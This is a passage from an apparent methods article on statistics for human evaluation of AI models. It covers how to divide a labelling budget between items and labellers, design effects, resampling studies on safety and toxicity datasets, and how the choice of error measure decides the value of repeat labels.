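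Preference votes have the same limit. If model B wins a share *p* of the votes, a 90% chance of detecting its lead requires about 2.63/(*p* − 0.5)² independent votes (Lee, 2026, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*). For a win rate of 55%, that is about 1,050 votes. If each person gives 50 votes and the correlation between one person's votes is 0.05, the design effect of 3.45 raises the number to about 3,630. Fifty people could not provide enough information however many votes each gave, because their votes would be worth at most 1,000 independent ones.

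Lee recommends estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, which is too few when the two models are close. In Lee's example, B wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that the full study needs 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, so the pilot can't show which model is ahead.

### Resampling with labellers tracked

In 2026, Pandita and colleagues measured how much significance tests change when an analysis keeps track of who gave each label. They created artificial datasets by drawing from real labels with replacement, in three ways:

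1. Draw items and labellers, then use each labeller's own labels on all the drawn items. A severe labeller affects every item, as in a real crossed design.
2. Draw items, then make a separate draw for each item from the people who labelled it. This breaks the connection between one person's labels on different items.
3. Draw batches of items, then draw items within each batch and one set of labellers for the whole batch.

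They used the first two methods on the DICES 350 safety conversations, which have a crossed design, and the last two on the Stanford toxicity comments, which have a batched design. They used only the second method on D3CODE, a cross-cultural dataset of 4,554 items labelled for offensiveness, so the D3CODE results don't show the effect of tracking.

Each simulation compared two artificial models with a reference panel drawn from the human labels. Model A was another draw from the same people on the same items. Model B was a similar draw with a fraction of its labels randomly changed. To see what chance alone would produce, the researchers also mixed A's and B's labels at random and scored the two mixtures. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of nine budgets, from 100 to 50,000 labels, with between one and 100 labels per item. The table shows the lowest budget at which some number of labels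 per item gave a p-value below 0.05:

| Data and measure | Share of B's labels changed | Labellers not tracked | Labellers tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 (p = 0.019) | 5,000 (p = 0.045) |
| Safety, mean absolute error | 30% | 1,000 (p = 0.020) | 1,000 (p = 0.032) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 (p = 0.035) | 2,500 (p = 0.009) |
| Toxicity, F1 | 30% | 500 (p = 0.018) | 1,000 (p = 0.039) |
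| Safety, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 (p = 0.017) | None up to 50,000 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 20% | 1,000 (p = 0.038) | 5,000 (p = 0.019) |

Accuracy here compares majority votes, and mean absolute error compares the shares of people who chose each label. Tracking labellers made every result in the table less certain or more expensive. At 5,000 safety labels, accuracy remained significant, but only just (p = 0.045). Each p-value comes from 1,000 simulations, so this one has a standard error of about 0.007. It is also the lowest of the p-values for different numbers of labels per item.

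The increase from 500 to 2,500 toxicity labels is imprecise because the budgets rise in large steps. The true thresholds could be from 250 to 500 labels without tracking and from 1,000 to 2,500 with it, so the ratio could be between two and ten. The third method also draws whole batches of comments. If comments in the same batch resemble each other, part of the increase comes from the comments rather than the labellers.

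### What the simulated models leave out

The simulation uses panels of people in place of models A and B, and gives B random errors at the same rate on every kind of item. Real models make systematic errors, such as missing sarcasm, and each may do better than the other on different kinds of item.

Each simulated model is also as severe or lenient as the people in its panel. The published procedure draws the panels separately, so A's panel may contain severe people and B's lenient ones. Two real classifiers tested against one answer key do not change when new labellers are drawn. The simulation could therefore exaggerate how many more labels a team needs to compare them.

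For chatbots, the simulation could err in the other direction. Nobody in it rates the models' answers, so it leaves out labellers' preferences for one model's style, which caused most of the uncertainty in the emoji study. It shows that a test can overstate the evidence by treating labels from the same person as independent, but it can't provide a general multiplier for budgets.

### The case for more items

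A translation study and a series of simulations seem to give opposite advice about repeat labels. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, analysed nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. Each translation of 181 documents received three ratings, from a pool of seven translators for German and six for Chinese. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller studies from these ratings and checked whether a second study ranked systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference.

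Riley and colleagues found that rating each document once produced more stable rankings of translation systems than rating half as many documents twice. Having one person rate every system's translation of a document also helped greatly, roughly doubling stability for German compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving raters equal workloads improved stability for German but reduced it for Chinese. The researchers still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training.

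The repeated studies all used the same six or seven translators, so one translator's preferences would recur across studies and make the ranking look stable. The results are good evidence for covering more documents, but not for using a small pool of translators.

Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, use a simple statistical model in which a score is the sum of a model's quality, the item's difficulty and independent noise. They prove that rating two items once each is more informative about a model's average than rating one item twice, because two ratings of one item share its difficulty. They also prove that comparisons are most precise when both models are rated on the same items. The statistical model has no term for labellers, so it can't show how many people should do the rating.

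### The case for more labels per item

Simulations that compare models with the whole spread of human opinion support the opposite advice, which is to collect more labels per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that as many as 100 labels per item could help when the measure was the absolute error in the average rating. Adding items helped more when the measure was how often one model came closer to the average rating than the other. Small changes in an item's average rating usually don't change which model is closer, so making that average more precise adds little.

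Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended this to labels without an order. They compared accuracy with total variation, which adds up the differences between the shares of labels that people and a model give to each category. The table shows the lowest budget that gave a significant result and the best division of it, again with 30% noise in model B:

| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: labels per item | Total variation: items |
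|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES 350 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, use these results to recommend adding items when testing a model's agreement with the majority, and adding labellers when testing how well it captures the range of opinion. They say about 1,000 labels can be enough if the split between items and labellers suits the measure.

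Teams should not copy these divisions directly, because the last column, which follows from the budgets, includes sets of six comments and even one, too few for choosing between models. Such small sets were enough in the simulation because model B had the same amount of noise on every item. Each simulated model also answered an item as many times as people labelled it, so part of the benefit of more labels came from measuring the models better. With a real model, a team can get more answers without paying labellers.

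### How the measure creates the conflict

A single comment shows why some measures need repeat labels. Suppose 50% of people would call it harmful. Model X correctly predicts 50% and model Y predicts 90%. The table shows the average absolute distance between each prediction and the share of sampled labellers who marked the comment:

| Labels on the comment | Model X | Model Y | Y's distance minus X's |
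|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

With one label, the sampled share is either 0 or 1, and both models are equally far from it on average. Adding more similar comments with one label each would therefore never reveal that X is better.

Squared error doesn't have this problem. If the label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, X's average squared error is 0.25. Y's is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.41. The gap of 0.16 stays the same however many labels each comment has, as long as the team scores each label separately and then averages the scores. A team can therefore test predictions about the spread of opinion with one label per comment. It needs repeat labels only if it uses a measure such as absolute distance or wants to know how opinion divides on particular comments.

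*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) is consistent with this. It predicted panels' labels in three emotion datasets and scored the predictions with a logarithmic measure that, like squared error, works with single labels. The first extra label on an item improved the score by 0.18 to 0.58, and the second by 0.07 to 0.22. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget evenly over items beat concentrating it, and the difference was significant in 14.

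For accuracy, repeat labels make the answer key better but the test smaller. Suppose two models match the true majority opinion on 90% and 85% of items and disagree with each other on 15%. Each labeller gives the majority's answer 80% of the time. With 5,000 labels and no labeller effects, the choice is:

| Division | Expected gap in accuracy | Standard error | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
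| 5,000 items, one label each | 3.0 points | 0.55 points | 5.5 |
| 1,000 items, majority of five labels | 4.4 points | 1.22 points | 3.6 |

With a fixed labelling budget, collecting one label per item understates the gap between models but detects it more reliably than collecting several labels each for fewer items. The result can differ when there are many categories or when labellers are close to guessing. For job tweets, which had 12 categories, it took many labels per tweet to identify the most common answer.

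### A worked allocation

The number of labels per item is a separate choice from the total number of labellers. Suppose a team can pay for 1,000 paired ratings, in which one person rates both models' answers to one prompt on a five-point scale. The difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across labellers (their preferences for one model), 0.5 across prompts (each model is better on some) and 1.0 for everything else. With equal workloads, the variance of the average difference is:

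0.3² / labellers + 0.5² / prompts + 1.0² / paired ratings

| Prompts | Labellers per prompt | Labellers in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0.16 |

The best plan gives 100 people ten prompts each, with no prompt shared. It has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.13 points, while dividing the same 1,000 prompts among ten people could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.28. In a crossed design, the only way to add labellers is to collect more labels on each prompt, so it is easy to confuse the benefit of more labellers with that of more labels per prompt. The best plan leaves no repeat labels for measuring agreement or detecting careless work, but a few shared prompts would provide them with little loss of precision.

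Adding labellers can also make the results worse if the analysis has to estimate something about each of them. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) ranks models from comparisons by several judges. Adding judges improved the ranking when there were many comparisons in total, but could make it worse when there were few, because each judge's results became too noisy.

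### Choosing test items and models to rate

Repeat labels are more valuable when they determine which items enter a test. ImageNet-v2, a replacement test set for image classifiers, contains photographs selected by the share of about ten labellers who accepted the proposed label, to match the original ImageNet. Some photographs reached a high share by luck. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) collected 40 new labels per photograph and found an average share of 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. They estimate that correcting for this leaves only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point fall in classifiers' accuracy between the two sets unexplained. A larger test set selected in the same way would have had the same bias.

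If there are many models, the team can also collect fewer labels for the weak ones. Zouhar and colleagues simulated this on 37 translation evaluations by choosing each model with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank. The correlation with the full ranking, weighted towards the top models, rose from 0.924 with equal allocation to 0.951. But the method could change the labellers' standards, because they see better and better translations as the evaluation proceeds. If that happens, a model rated mostly late will get lower scores than an equally good one rated early.
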